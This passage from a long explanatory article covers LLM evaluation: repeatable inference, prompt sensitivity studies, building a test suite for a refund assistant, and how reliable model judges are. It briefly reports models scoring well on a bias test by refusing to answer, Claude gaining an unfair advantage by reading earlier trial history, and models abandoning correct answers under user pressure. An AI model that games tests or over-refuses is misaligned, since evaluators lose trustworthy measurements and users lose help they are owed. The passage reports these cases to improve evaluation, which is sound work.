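Their own system, LLM-42, avoids this by checking the replies afterwards:

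1. It writes a few dozen tokens with the ordinary fast kernels.
2. It recomputes those tokens together in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch and replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check.
4. It discards the rest and continues from there.

Checking is fast because the GPU can process many existing tokens at once, whereas it has to generate new ones in sequence. More than half of the replies needed no correction. When one request in eleven had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second. A developer can switch the check on for individual requests, so a shop could use it for its tests and leave it off for customers to keep their replies fast.

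Zhao and colleagues' CoRun instead pads every batch with dummy tokens so that its size stays constant while the model generates text. This works well for large test runs but wastes most of the hardware's capacity when only a few requests are active.

Newer systems can give repeatable replies with much less slowdown. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but results vary because the software switches between kernels as the load changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing repeatable modes. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 model and reports minimal overhead in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). By late 2026, then, the loss of speed had become a weak reason for a provider not to offer repeatable replies.

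CoRun's guarantee holds when the other requests change, but not when the hardware, kernel version, number format or number of GPUs sharing the work changes. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two implementations can each be repeatable and still disagree with each other. More precise arithmetic reduces these differences. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers throughout, the variation in accuracy across their twelve set-ups fell to zero or a fraction of a point. Storing the weights in 32 bits takes twice as much memory as storing them in 16, so the team also built a version that stores them in 16 bits and calculates in 32.

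### Changes on the provider's side

Most developers rent access to a model and can't control any of this. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in how the company served its Claude models in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs these models on three kinds of chip. A routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change to how the company spread its traffic raised this to 16 percent in the worst hour.

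Another fault involved the routine that finds the most likely tokens. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software on Google's chips sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. When engineers removed the workaround the following August, they exposed a deeper bug that gave completely wrong results at certain batch sizes, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

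Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems that users were reporting. A shop using the model would have had even less chance of telling them apart from ordinary variation. Providers can also replace the model behind a name, and no seed protects against that. (Developers catch such changes by rerunning their tests.)

### Repeating an answer and foreseeing one

Some researchers argue that repeatability is the wrong goal. In *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues point out that a model defines a distribution over replies, so testing one fixed reply per prompt misses the rest. They report that such tests underestimate rare, dangerous outputs.

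For example, suppose again that the refund assistant promises too much in 0.2 percent of replies to the message about the coat, at the temperature customers get. A tester who sets the temperature to zero, uses batch-invariant kernels and sends the message 1,000 times will get the same reply each time. If that reply follows the rule, the tester will see no failures.

This is a good argument against testing at temperature zero when customers get a different temperature, but a poor one against repeatable arithmetic, which also works with sampling. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested CoRun at a temperature of 0.6 with a fixed seed. A tester can run 1,000 different seeds, estimate how often the assistant breaks the rule, and then replay the failures exactly to find out what went wrong. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish identical output from *distributional reproducibility*, where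 individual replies vary but their frequencies stay the same, which is enough for estimating a failure rate.

Suppose the shop sets the temperature to zero and runs the model on its own hardware with batch-invariant kernels. Each input now has exactly one reply, so the probability of a bad promise is either zero or one, and a single trial shows which. But that result holds only for that exact text. If another customer writes "zipper" instead of "zip", the shop has to run the new input to find out what the reply will be. If the system prompt includes today's date, even the same message will be a new input tomorrow. The failure rate for December is now the share of that month's messages that get a bad promise, and the shop still has to estimate it from a sample.

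A system can also be predictable without giving identical replies. The 1,000 replies about Feynman came in 80 versions, but every one gave his date of birth as May 11, 1918. A prediction of that date would have been right every time, even with the ordinary kernels and their rounding differences.

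## How much does rewording a prompt change the result?

*Prompt sensitivity* is the change in behaviour when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning. Suppose the developer of the refund assistant finds "Never promise more than the payable amount" too stern and changes it to "Do not promise customers more than the payable amount". The assistant's job is the same, but the model receives different text, so every token score may shift a little. Customers vary their wording too, writing "zip", "zipper" or "ziper" for the same thing.

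Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning takes some care. If the developer had replaced "promise" with "offer", the new rule might have forbidden a voucher that the old one allowed. An assistant that then stopped giving vouchers would be following its instructions, so the change shouldn't count as prompt sensitivity.

### Spread, rankings and flips

To measure prompt sensitivity, a tester writes several wordings, runs the same test cases with each and compares the results. The simplest measure is the *spread*, which is either the gap between the best and worst pass rates or the standard deviation of all the pass rates. If five wordings of the refund prompt pass 96, 97, 95, 97 and 91 percent of cases, the gap is six points.

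People who compare models also want to know whether the wording changes which model comes out ahead. They rank the models under two wordings and compute Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₖ² / (K(K² − 1))

Here K is the number of models and dₖ is the difference between model k's two ranks. The result is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. With four models, swapping the top two gives 0.8.

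Neither measure shows what happens to individual cases. Two wordings can each pass 90 of 100 cases but fail on a different ten, so that 20 customers would be treated differently. Some researchers therefore count the share of cases on which every wording gets the same verdict. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a study from Meta, use a related measure. If qᵢ is the share of wordings under which case i passes, the variance of all the verdicts splits into two parts:

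total variance = variance of qᵢ across cases + average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)

The first term on the right of the equation comes from some cases being harder than others, and the remainder comes from verdicts that change with the wording. *Brittleness* is the remainder as a share of the total. It is zero if an assistant fails the same cases under every wording, and one if every case fails under the same share of wordings.

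### The early findings

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) describes two early studies of prompt sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spaces, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent formats. Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) evaluated 6.5 million instances across 20 models and 39 tasks, and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

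Cao and colleagues (2024) studied how models perform with the worst wording of a prompt, because a user may happen to write it. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.38 percent with the worst prompt, 45.48 points below its score with the best. This 70-billion-weight model had a higher average score than the 7-billion-weight version in the same family, but its scores varied slightly more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.156 compared with 0.133.

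### Is the model sensitive, or the grader?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity to rewording came from how researchers graded the answers. Many early studies used *log-likelihood scoring*, in which the model writes nothing, and software computes the probability it assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question and counts the most probable one as its answer. Other studies let the model write freely, then searched the text for an answer in a fixed format. Either method can mark a model wrong if it would phrase the correct answer differently from the listed option or expected format, and a new prompt can change how it would phrase the answer.

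To test this, Hua and colleagues ran seven models at temperature zero on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), with 12 prompt templates each. The templates differed in their instructions, how they labelled the options and how they asked for a reply. The researchers graded the responses with the older methods and again with a model judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response.

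On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the effect of rewording the prompt depended heavily on the grader. With log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the model judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92 for the same four open models.

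Code can also grade well. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the code checked whether two expressions were mathematically equal, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either grader.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau et al., 2026) gives further reason to distrust log-likelihood scoring. The researchers trained one small model on English text and another on its Spanish translation, so that both had seen the same facts. On translated versions of one test, log-likelihood scoring put the English model 5.3 points ahead. When the models had to write their answers, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent. Log-likelihood scoring had apparently rewarded familiarity with the benchmark's phrasing. The researchers report similar effects of phrasing in open models with 70 and 120 billion weights.

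The early figures are therefore poor evidence of how much a model's written answers change. But Hua and colleagues' own results still show more sensitivity to rewording than their conclusion suggests. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, they report a rank correlation of 0.90 using the model judge, against 0.15 using the older method. The 0.90 includes three commercial models that the older method could not score. For the four open models that both methods scored, the correlation using the judge was only 0.50.

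Rewording also changed whether individual answers were right. Human annotators graded the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong on 73 percent of questions, but on only 52 percent of GPQA questions. Two templates chosen at random would agree more often than this, because 12 templates give more chances for one to differ.

Strict grading is also sometimes the correct choice. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, gives an example in which a model had to return a diagnosis under the label "answer". After a change of vocabulary in the prompt, it gave the right diagnosis under the label "My answer is". A model judge would pass this, but a program looking for "answer" would find nothing. The refund assistant's harness is just as strict about tool calls, so if a new wording makes the model write them in the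 wrong format, customers don't get their refunds. A tester should grade the output by what the surrounding software can use. (Model judges also have prompts, and their verdicts can depend on the wording.)

### Evidence from newer models

Several 2026 studies found that rewording a prompt had little effect on average results. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three quite different prompts. One asked for the answer, another described an expert instructor and prescribed a method, and the last demanded a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent. Ku showed statistically that any difference between prompts was smaller than two points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

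These prompts differ more than paraphrases do, which makes the result stronger. However, GPT-5 got only about a dozen questions wrong, so there may have been few questions where it was close to changing its answer. The two smallest models scored around 60 percent, and Ku could not establish the same equivalence for them.

Ku's study also shows that a small test can show a large effect of wording that a larger test does not reproduce. On a separate set of 77 questions, one of the small models scored 53 percent with the plain prompt and 70 percent when asked for a single letter. On the 1,037 questions, the same model scored 63.2 and 62.7 percent.

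Models can also be robust to rewording when a question has no correct answer. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models what to deal with first in everyday situations. In one, rain falls on a dog in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour. The researchers had a model paraphrase the questions, removed any paraphrase that either of two model judges rejected, and tested four models on the remaining 262. DeepSeek V4 Pro put the person or animal first in 14.7 percent of answers to the original questions and 11.7 percent of answers to the paraphrases. None of the four models showed a statistically reliable change. For one of them, though, the uncertainty ranged from a fall of 22 percentage points to a rise of 10, so the test could not rule out a large effect.

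In another experiment, Li and colleagues inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning to the effect that protecting a living being should come before protecting property. Across four models, the share of answers that put the person or animal first was 19 to 38 percentage points higher than with a neutral sentence of the same length. The content of the text strongly affected these choices, even though paraphrasing had little measurable effect.

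Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found that five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine out of ten moral dilemmas. With so few dilemmas, the true rate could be about 20 points away. *KairosAgent* (2026) describes a system closer to the refund assistant: a forecasting system whose system prompt includes a policy on using tools. Rewording the policy changed accuracy by at most 1.95 points on three datasets, and not always in the same direction.

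The strongest evidence on the other side is Romanou and colleagues' study, because it includes recent commercial models and many kinds of change. They altered the questions in eight benchmarks, and their checks found that 99.8 percent of the judged alterations kept all crucial information. The table gives the largest fall in accuracy within each group of changes, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

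| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The models had to write the letter of their answer, so log-likelihood scoring can't explain these falls. A single change altered the ranking of models in 63 percent of cases. But the table shows the worst version in each group, and a typical one causes a smaller fall. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs. They treat their estimate of the share due to wording as an upper limit.

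For most of the models, paraphrasing did far less harm than typos. One reason may be that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model may reword a question in standard phrasing that is easier for other models to process. Hua and colleagues and Li and colleagues also used paraphrases written by models, so their results may be a poor guide to how models respond to customers who write in a hurry on their phones.

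Other reports of high sensitivity are weaker than they look. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, asked three models to choose 20 genes for further study from a list of 127, using two prompts described as equivalent. Each model gave nearly the same list every time it received the same prompt, but Gemini 3's lists for the two prompts had a similarity of 0.08, which for lists of 20 means three genes in common. However, one prompt asked for a balance between the size of a gene's effect and its statistical evidence, while the other put size first and used the evidence only to break ties, so a model that follows instructions should give different lists. Claude Opus 4.5 gave identical lists for both prompts, which suggests robustness, but in a related task it named 20 genes per run that were not in the data.

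Alkaeed also reports that reordering a prompt changed one diagnosis from chronic lung disease to fluid in the lungs. That would be a serious failure, but the study tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so we can infer little from it about the models a hospital would use in late 2026.

For capable recent models, carefully paraphrasing a prompt usually changes the average score by a couple of points or less, though GPT-5 with minimal reasoning is an exception. Most of these tests used questions that the model answers in one step, so they don't show that rules in a long system prompt are equally robust. Just moving such a rule can change how often a model follows it.

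### Why small changes can matter

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain the effect using a Taylor expansion, a standard way of estimating how much a function's output changes when its input changes slightly. The argument has four steps:

1. As a prompt passes through the layers of a network, the model represents it as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*. Two wordings give two hidden states, h₀ and h₁, with a difference of Δh = h₁ − h₀.
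2. For a small difference, the change in the log probability of the next token is roughly the slope at h₀ times Δh. The slope, or *gradient* g, records how strongly the log probability responds to each number in the hidden state.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change can't exceed the length of the gradient times the length of the difference, written ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖.
4. If the network brought equivalent wordings closer together as it processed them, Δh would shrink towards zero and the probabilities would have to match. If it moves them apart, nothing in this argument forces them to match.

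Liu and Chu found that language models move the hidden states of equivalent prompts apart. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the distance between them grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of gradient and distance still increased. By contrast, an image classifier moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. When Liu and Chu forced the hidden states of two equivalent prompts to coincide at a chosen layer, prompt sensitivity fell, as expected if it depends on the distance between them.

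In the same measurements, on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing and punctuation, then paraphrases. This fits the pattern in Romanou and colleagues' table. A typo can split a familiar word into unusual tokens, whereas a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged.

This explains why equivalent prompts can give different answers, but it doesn't predict which ones will, because a high upper bound allows a large change without causing one. The approximation in step 2 is also most accurate when Δh is small, while the main finding is that Δh becomes large. The comparison with the image classifier isn't quite fair either, because Liu and Chu scaled the image vectors to length one. No two of those vectors could be more than 2 apart, so a distance of 70 must be on a different scale. The 11 models they tested each had at most 4 billion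 weights.

Like a rounding error, a rewording is most likely to change an answer when the most likely next tokens had similar probabilities. This may be why rewording barely changed GPT-5's LSAT scores but changed Gemma-2's answers to many GPQA questions.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked inside 50 open models in another way. They divided a model's score for the correct answer into *interactions*, the extra effects that groups of words have together. For example, "green hand" can mean a beginner, although neither word does alone. If v is the score when the model sees only certain words, the interaction between these two is:

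v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

Qin and colleagues then made small changes to the format, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Even when the model's answer stayed the same, most of the important interactions reversed direction or changed in size by more than a factor of two. The researchers regard this as hidden unreliability, which goes further than the evidence, since many combinations of interactions can add up to the same score and a customer receives only the answer. Still, their measure tends to be higher in models whose answers change more often, so it may serve as an early warning.

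They found less sensitivity in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and in models that use all their weights for every token instead of a selected part. They also found that adding examples to the prompt reduces sensitivity, which a developer can do without changing the model. In most models, a single worked example brought the largest improvement.

### Testing with several wordings

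Sadrieh tested four open models and found that one template was rarely the best or the worst for every example. On average, 54 percent of the variation for individual examples came from the combination of wording and example, so a phrase that helped with one question could hurt with another. For example, rewording a refund prompt may improve its results on complaints about zips but worsen them on lost parcels.

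The shop should therefore test several wordings and report the range along with the average. For the five wordings above, it would report "95.2 percent on average, from 91 to 97". If a colleague proposes a prompt that scores 97, the shop can see that this is within the range it already gets from rephrasing. Hua and colleagues found that on ARC-Challenge, 12 templates gave nearly the same results as more than 100, so a dozen may be enough for similar tests.

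People as well as models should write the rewordings, and someone should check that they mean the same thing. *AlienBench* (2026), which asks models to invent alien creatures, uses five rewordings written by hand and compares how models rank under each. But one of them adds that the creature "evolved" on its planet, which might affect what a model invents.

When a study measures some other effect, the variation between wordings provides a baseline for judging the size of that effect. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tests whether pressure from a user makes models abandon correct answers. It uses four wordings for each kind of pressure, and the variation between kinds was 2.1 times the variation between wordings. With only one wording of each kind, a reader could not have known whether the pressure or the phrasing caused the differences.

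With small samples, results can differ between wordings by chance alone. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models bring up stored memories where they don't belong, Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from 68 to 76 percent after paraphrasing, which is four more failures in 50 samples. Running the original wording several times shows how much the result varies without rewording, and only variation beyond that counts as prompt sensitivity.

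The shop should also treat its own wording separately from its customers'. It will use one system prompt, so it can choose a wording, test that exact text and leave it unchanged. If it picks the highest scorer of a dozen wordings, that score is probably partly luck and needs checking on new cases. The shop can't choose how customers write, and it wants to know the failure rate on their real messages, so its test cases should include slang and typos such as "ziper" about as often as customers use them.

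## How is an evaluation suite built, and who grades the answers?

The developer of the refund assistant starts with a prompt and a rough idea of what the assistant should do. The easiest way to learn more is to send it messages and read the replies. The developer can try forty or so in an afternoon, and they should differ in ways that might matter. Some should come from polite customers and some from furious ones, and the age of the coat should vary, perhaps from twelve days to forty-two. One message might leave out the order number, and another might insist that an employee called Dave has already agreed to refund the full $120.

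*Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) introduced a tool from Anthropic that helps developers build evaluation suites. In *Claude's new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026), who teaches a course on evaluation, describes trying it with a colleague on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant. The tool offered them a menu of possible failures to test before they had read any conversations. They picked the recommended one, about transferring calls to a person, without knowing whether the assistant had that problem. Husain thought the tool was unusually good at finding real problems but wanted developers to read the data before choosing what to test.

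### From failures to test cases

Suppose 12 of the 40 replies are faulty. The developer writes a short note on each and groups similar notes together. Five replies offered more than the payable amount. Four of those added a voucher for an upset customer, and the other offered the $120 that Dave had supposedly agreed to. Three replies quoted a figure before looking up the order, two refused customers who were entitled to money, and two were far too long.

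The shop needs to decide how to treat vouchers before the developer can write a test for them. Anthropic's January 2026 guide to agent evaluations describes a good test case as one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Two managers at this shop might disagree, because nobody has decided whether a voucher counts towards the payable amount. If the owner decides that it does, the developer can put this in the prompt as well as in the tests, which may fix the problem straight away.

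The developer then writes several test cases for each type of failure, since a single message about Dave shows little. They vary who made the supposed promise, how much it was for and how the customer brings it up. Each case also needs an order record for the lookup to return.

| Customer's message | Order record | The reply passes if it | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The zip broke, and I want a refund | $120, 42 days ago | promises no more than $60 | Model judge |
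| Dave said I'd get it all back | $120, 42 days ago | promises no more than $60 and does not confirm Dave's offer | Model judge |
| The zip broke (no order number) | None | asks for the number and issues no refund | Model judge and code |
| The zip broke, and I want a refund | $120, 12 days ago | leads to a refund of exactly $120 | Code |
| What is your refund policy? | $120, 12 days ago | explains the policy and issues no refund | Model judge and code |

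The January guide suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple cases drawn from real failures. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends 50 to 200 for a collection that developers can run after every change. (How small a difference a suite of that size can detect is a statistical question.)

Once the shop has customers, it can build test cases from their messages. Martin's tool looks for inputs in past conversations first, then in bug reports and support tickets. Next it turns to five to ten cases written by hand, and finally to cases that a model generates from the application's code. But Martin points out that people often ask for what they expect to work, so a suite made only from their messages may be too easy.

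Martin also warns against choosing cases because the current model fails them. Every model has its own odd weaknesses, so such a suite may measure one model's weaknesses and become useless when the shop switches models. Before adding a hard case, the developer should be able to explain why it is hard. The developer can still start from real failures, since a false promise that cost the shop money deserves a test whichever model made it.

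However, the pass rate on a suite built from failures does not estimate how often customers will encounter a failure. Suppose the assistant fails with 20 percent of angry customers and 1 percent of the rest. If half the test cases involve angry customers, the failure rate on the suite will be 10.5 percent. If only 5 percent of real customers are angry, the true rate is just under 2 percent. The developer can reweight the results to match real traffic, or estimate the rate from a separate random sample of real messages.

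### Cases where the assistant should hold back

An assistant that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a suite that tested only for excessive promises. Researchers at Anthropic ran into this problem with BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of their models had a bias score of zero because they weren't answering the questions. The scores had looked like progress until one of the test's developers asked whether the models were answering at all.

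An evaluation suite should test both cases where a behaviour is wanted and cases where it is not. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it included questions that call for a search, such as today's weather, and questions that do not, such as who founded Apple. A model that searched for everything would have scored well on a suite with only the first kind. Even with both kinds, the team needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to get the balance right.

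The refund suite therefore needs customers who should get the full $120 and customers who have not asked for money. It should also include a few messages where the danger has nothing to do with refunds. According to Anthropic's guide *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), a safety evaluation measures a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe that harm would be, rather than the model's capabilities. Harm can follow from a request for something harmful, or from an innocent question with a dangerous wrong answer, such as one about the dose of a drug. Even at a clothes shop, one person may ask for another customer's address, and someone else may ask how to get a stain out of a coat and, given a wrong answer, mix bleach with ammonia.

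Severity matters for refunds too. Promises of $62 and $1,200 both break the rule, so a pass-or-fail verdict would hide the difference. The developer can record the amount as well.

### Code, people and models as graders

Code is by far the cheapest grader. Commey's rough estimates for grading a thousand outputs are one cent for exact matching, $10 to $50 for a model judge and more than $1,000 for people. Code also gives the same verdict every time. A first attempt at checking the promise rule might look like this:

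```
import re

def over_limit(reply, payable):
    amounts = re.findall(r"\$(\d+(?:\.\d+)?)", reply)
    return any(float(a) > payable for a in amounts)
```

The function finds every dollar figure in the reply and reports a violation if any is larger than the payable amount. It wrongly flags "You paid $120, so we can refund $60". It misses "We'll refund you in full", which contains no figure. It also misses a promise of $1,200, because it extracts only the digits before the comma and treats the amount as $1. The developer can fix the comma handling, but no list of patterns will cover every way of promising money in English.

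Code works much better on tool calls. The refund tool takes its amount in a separate field, so one comparison shows whether the assistant tried to refund too much. Anthropic's *Test plugins with evals* lists this kind of check alongside text patterns and model judges.

An overly strict check can also make a good system look bad. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After the team fixed these problems and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95 percent. The guide also advises against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, since a system may reach the right result in a way nobody anticipated. The shop's only rule about sequence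 is that the lookup comes before any talk of money, so it should check that and leave the other steps free.

Human graders notice faults that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as a refund offer that is correct but insulting, but they are slow and disagree with each other. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten professional annotators who rated 650 items gave identical ratings about 78 percent of the time. Older documentation from Anthropic advised developers to avoid human grading if possible and to prefer many automatically graded cases to a few graded by hand. The company's January 2026 guide gives people the smaller but essential job of checking that the automatic graders are right.

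A model judge can recognise "We'll refund you in full" as a promise of $120. It receives the customer's message, the reply and a *rubric* that sets out what to look for. The older documentation allowed a scale from 1 to 5, whereas Martin recommends claims that the judge can check, such as "The reply offers no more than $60 in money and vouchers combined" rather than "The reply handles the refund well". The January guide recommends using a separate judge for each aspect of quality and allowing the answer "Unknown", so that a judge doesn't invent a verdict when it lacks information.

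Separate graders also make a failure easier to diagnose. The tool Husain tried produced one grader for four faults in call transfers, and a conversation passed only if it had none of them. When the score from such a grader falls, the developer can't tell which fault has become more common. Husain thought code could have checked three of the four.

### Reading the transcripts

The first full run of a suite often exposes more problems in the suite than in the assistant. If a capable model fails a case on every trial, Anthropic suspects the case before the model. One task in Terminal-Bench, a set of tests for coding agents, required a script without specifying where to save it, but the grader checked only one location. The developer can catch such errors by writing a known good output for each case, called a reference solution, and confirming that every grader passes it.

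The shop's test database also has to return to its original state after each trial. Otherwise the first trial may refund order A173, and in the second the customer will already have the money. Data left over from earlier trials can also raise scores. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading their history in the project's files.

Some failures are matters of opinion. Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking test because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. Anthropic presents this as a limitation of the test, but an airline might well agree that the model failed.

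Martin gives two further signs of a faulty suite. One is that stronger models, or the same model with more time to reason, do not score higher. The other is that results vary a lot between runs, which often means that a case is ambiguous or a grader is inconsistent. But results can also vary on a clear case because the assistant's behaviour varies, for example if it offers a voucher in only half its replies. To check the grader, the developer can save the replies and grade each of them twice. If the two verdicts on the same reply differ, the grader is causing at least some of the variation.

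### Testing without a right answer

If the shop has ten thousand old messages and nobody has time to write a criterion for each, it can still check *properties* that every good reply should have. For example, the reply should be under 150 words, and any refund amount it contains should match the one in the tool call. Commey suggests breaking vague requirements down into such properties. For a chatbot that answers from a set of documents, "accurate" might become three checks: the documents support every factual claim, dates and numbers match the source, and the chatbot declines to answer when the documents are insufficient.

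A *metamorphic test* compares the outputs for two related inputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right output for either input, only how the two outputs should be related. Changing "zip" to "zipper" in the message about the coat should leave the offer the same, while changing the order record from 42 days to 12 should double it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) combined these ideas in CheckList, a method for testing language software. CheckList has three kinds of test. A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known answer. An invariance test makes a change to the input that should not affect the output, and a directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. In a user study, people working with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

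Much recent research on language models uses the same logic on a larger scale. Romanou and colleagues' altered benchmarks are in effect invariance tests, since a typo should not change the answer to a science question. *Talked Out of the Truth* is in effect an invariance test too, because pressure from a user should not change a correct answer.

Metamorphic tests have two weaknesses that matter for the refund assistant. The assistant could pass every invariance test by offering every customer nothing, so the shop still needs some cases with known answers. Random variation can also look like a failure. If the assistant gives a voucher in 30 percent of its replies to an angry customer, two runs on the same message will differ on whether they include a voucher 42 percent of the time. The tester therefore needs several runs of each version, as with rewordings of a prompt.

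### How reliable are model judges?

Subasic and colleagues measured how much rewording a judge's prompt changes its verdicts, using five models as judges and 12 datasets. The judges performed six kinds of grading task, such as deciding whether an answer was correct or whether a reply in a conversation was interesting. The researchers tested the original version of each grading prompt and four paraphrases. They set the temperature close to zero to limit other sources of variation.

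They measured agreement with *kappa*, which allows for the fact that judges sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two judges each pass 90 percent of replies. Even if they chose at random, they would agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91 percent, kappa is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5.

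When a judge received the same prompt five times, kappa was 0.89. When the wording changed, kappa fell to 0.24 according to the paper's headline figure, although the results for individual tasks average 0.40. Human annotators who received the same rewordings had a kappa of 0.80.

The paraphrases were not perfect. One prompt asked whether a response was "understandable", while its paraphrase set a slightly higher standard by asking whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". People gave the pairs of prompts 76 out of 100 for describing the same task. These differences can explain only part of the fall, since they had much less effect on the human annotators.

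The effect depended heavily on what the judge had to decide. Kappa averaged 0.26 when judges rated the overall quality of a conversation, but 0.69 when they decided whether an answer followed from the evidence supplied, a task on which one model, Kimi-K2.5, reached 0.90. This suggests giving the refund judge the order record and asking whether the reply promises more than $60, rather than whether it is good.

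Rewording also sometimes changed how the models ranked. When a judge graded four models' answers to factual questions, 43 percent of the ranks changed from one wording to another, while none changed on one set of conversations. The ranking was least stable on factual questions, which is surprising because judges were otherwise fairly consistent on them. The four models may have scored so closely that a few changed verdicts reordered them.

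Most of the judges in this study were not leading models in late 2026. Subasic and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 and concluded that the problem extends to newer models. But they report how GPT-5.1's verdicts compare with those of the older GPT-4o, not how GPT-5.1's own verdicts change with the wording, so this is weak evidence about how much wording affects newer judges.

Using several wordings seems to help. On three datasets with human ratings, the judge's scores had a correlation with people's of 0.42 to 0.49 with the original prompt, and 0.54 or 0.55 when averaged over five wordings. Accepting a score only when more than half of the wordings agreed on it raised the correlation to between 0.55 and 0.63. However, this rule leaves out every case without a majority, which was about 41 percent of cases on rating scales. When the researchers put those cases back using their average scores,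 the result was worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets. Much of the apparent gain from the majority rule may therefore have come from leaving out difficult cases. The researchers also note that some of the benefit of using several wordings may come from judging several times, whatever the wording.

For yes-or-no questions, the verdict from the original prompt matched the majority 94.7 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for rating scales. Subasic and colleagues conclude that a single wording is enough for yes-or-no questions. That conclusion may be too generous, because kappa was also low for these questions. If nearly all replies deserve to pass, judges can agree on almost everything and still disagree about the few bad replies, which are the ones the shop wants to find.

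Zheng and colleagues (2023), whose work Subasic and colleagues discuss, studied biases that have been known for longer, in which a judge favours an answer because of its position or length. Position matters when a judge compares replies from the old and new versions of the assistant. Martin's tool puts the two replies in random order and does not reveal which is which, so the bias favours neither version on average. The developer can also ask the judge twice, once in each order, and count a win only if the same reply wins both times. A bias towards longer replies is harder to cancel, and it would count against an assistant whose prompt tells it to keep replies short.

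Both Martin and a set of evaluation criteria from Anthropic recommend grading answers with a different model from the one being tested. A model that tends to treat vouchers as separate from refunds when it writes a reply may well make the same mistake when it grades one. A different model can share the mistake, especially if its developers trained it on similar text.

Temperature also affects agreement. When Subasic and colleagues repeated the same prompts at a temperature of 0.7, kappa was 0.39, about as low as when they changed the wording. A developer should therefore run the judge at a temperature near zero where the model allows it, even if the assistant runs at a higher one.

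### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Under Anthropic's criteria, researchers should also compare their graders with human experts and report how well they agree. A single agreement figure can be misleading. If 95 percent of replies are good, a grader that passes every reply agrees with the experts 95 percent of the time but never catches a bad one.

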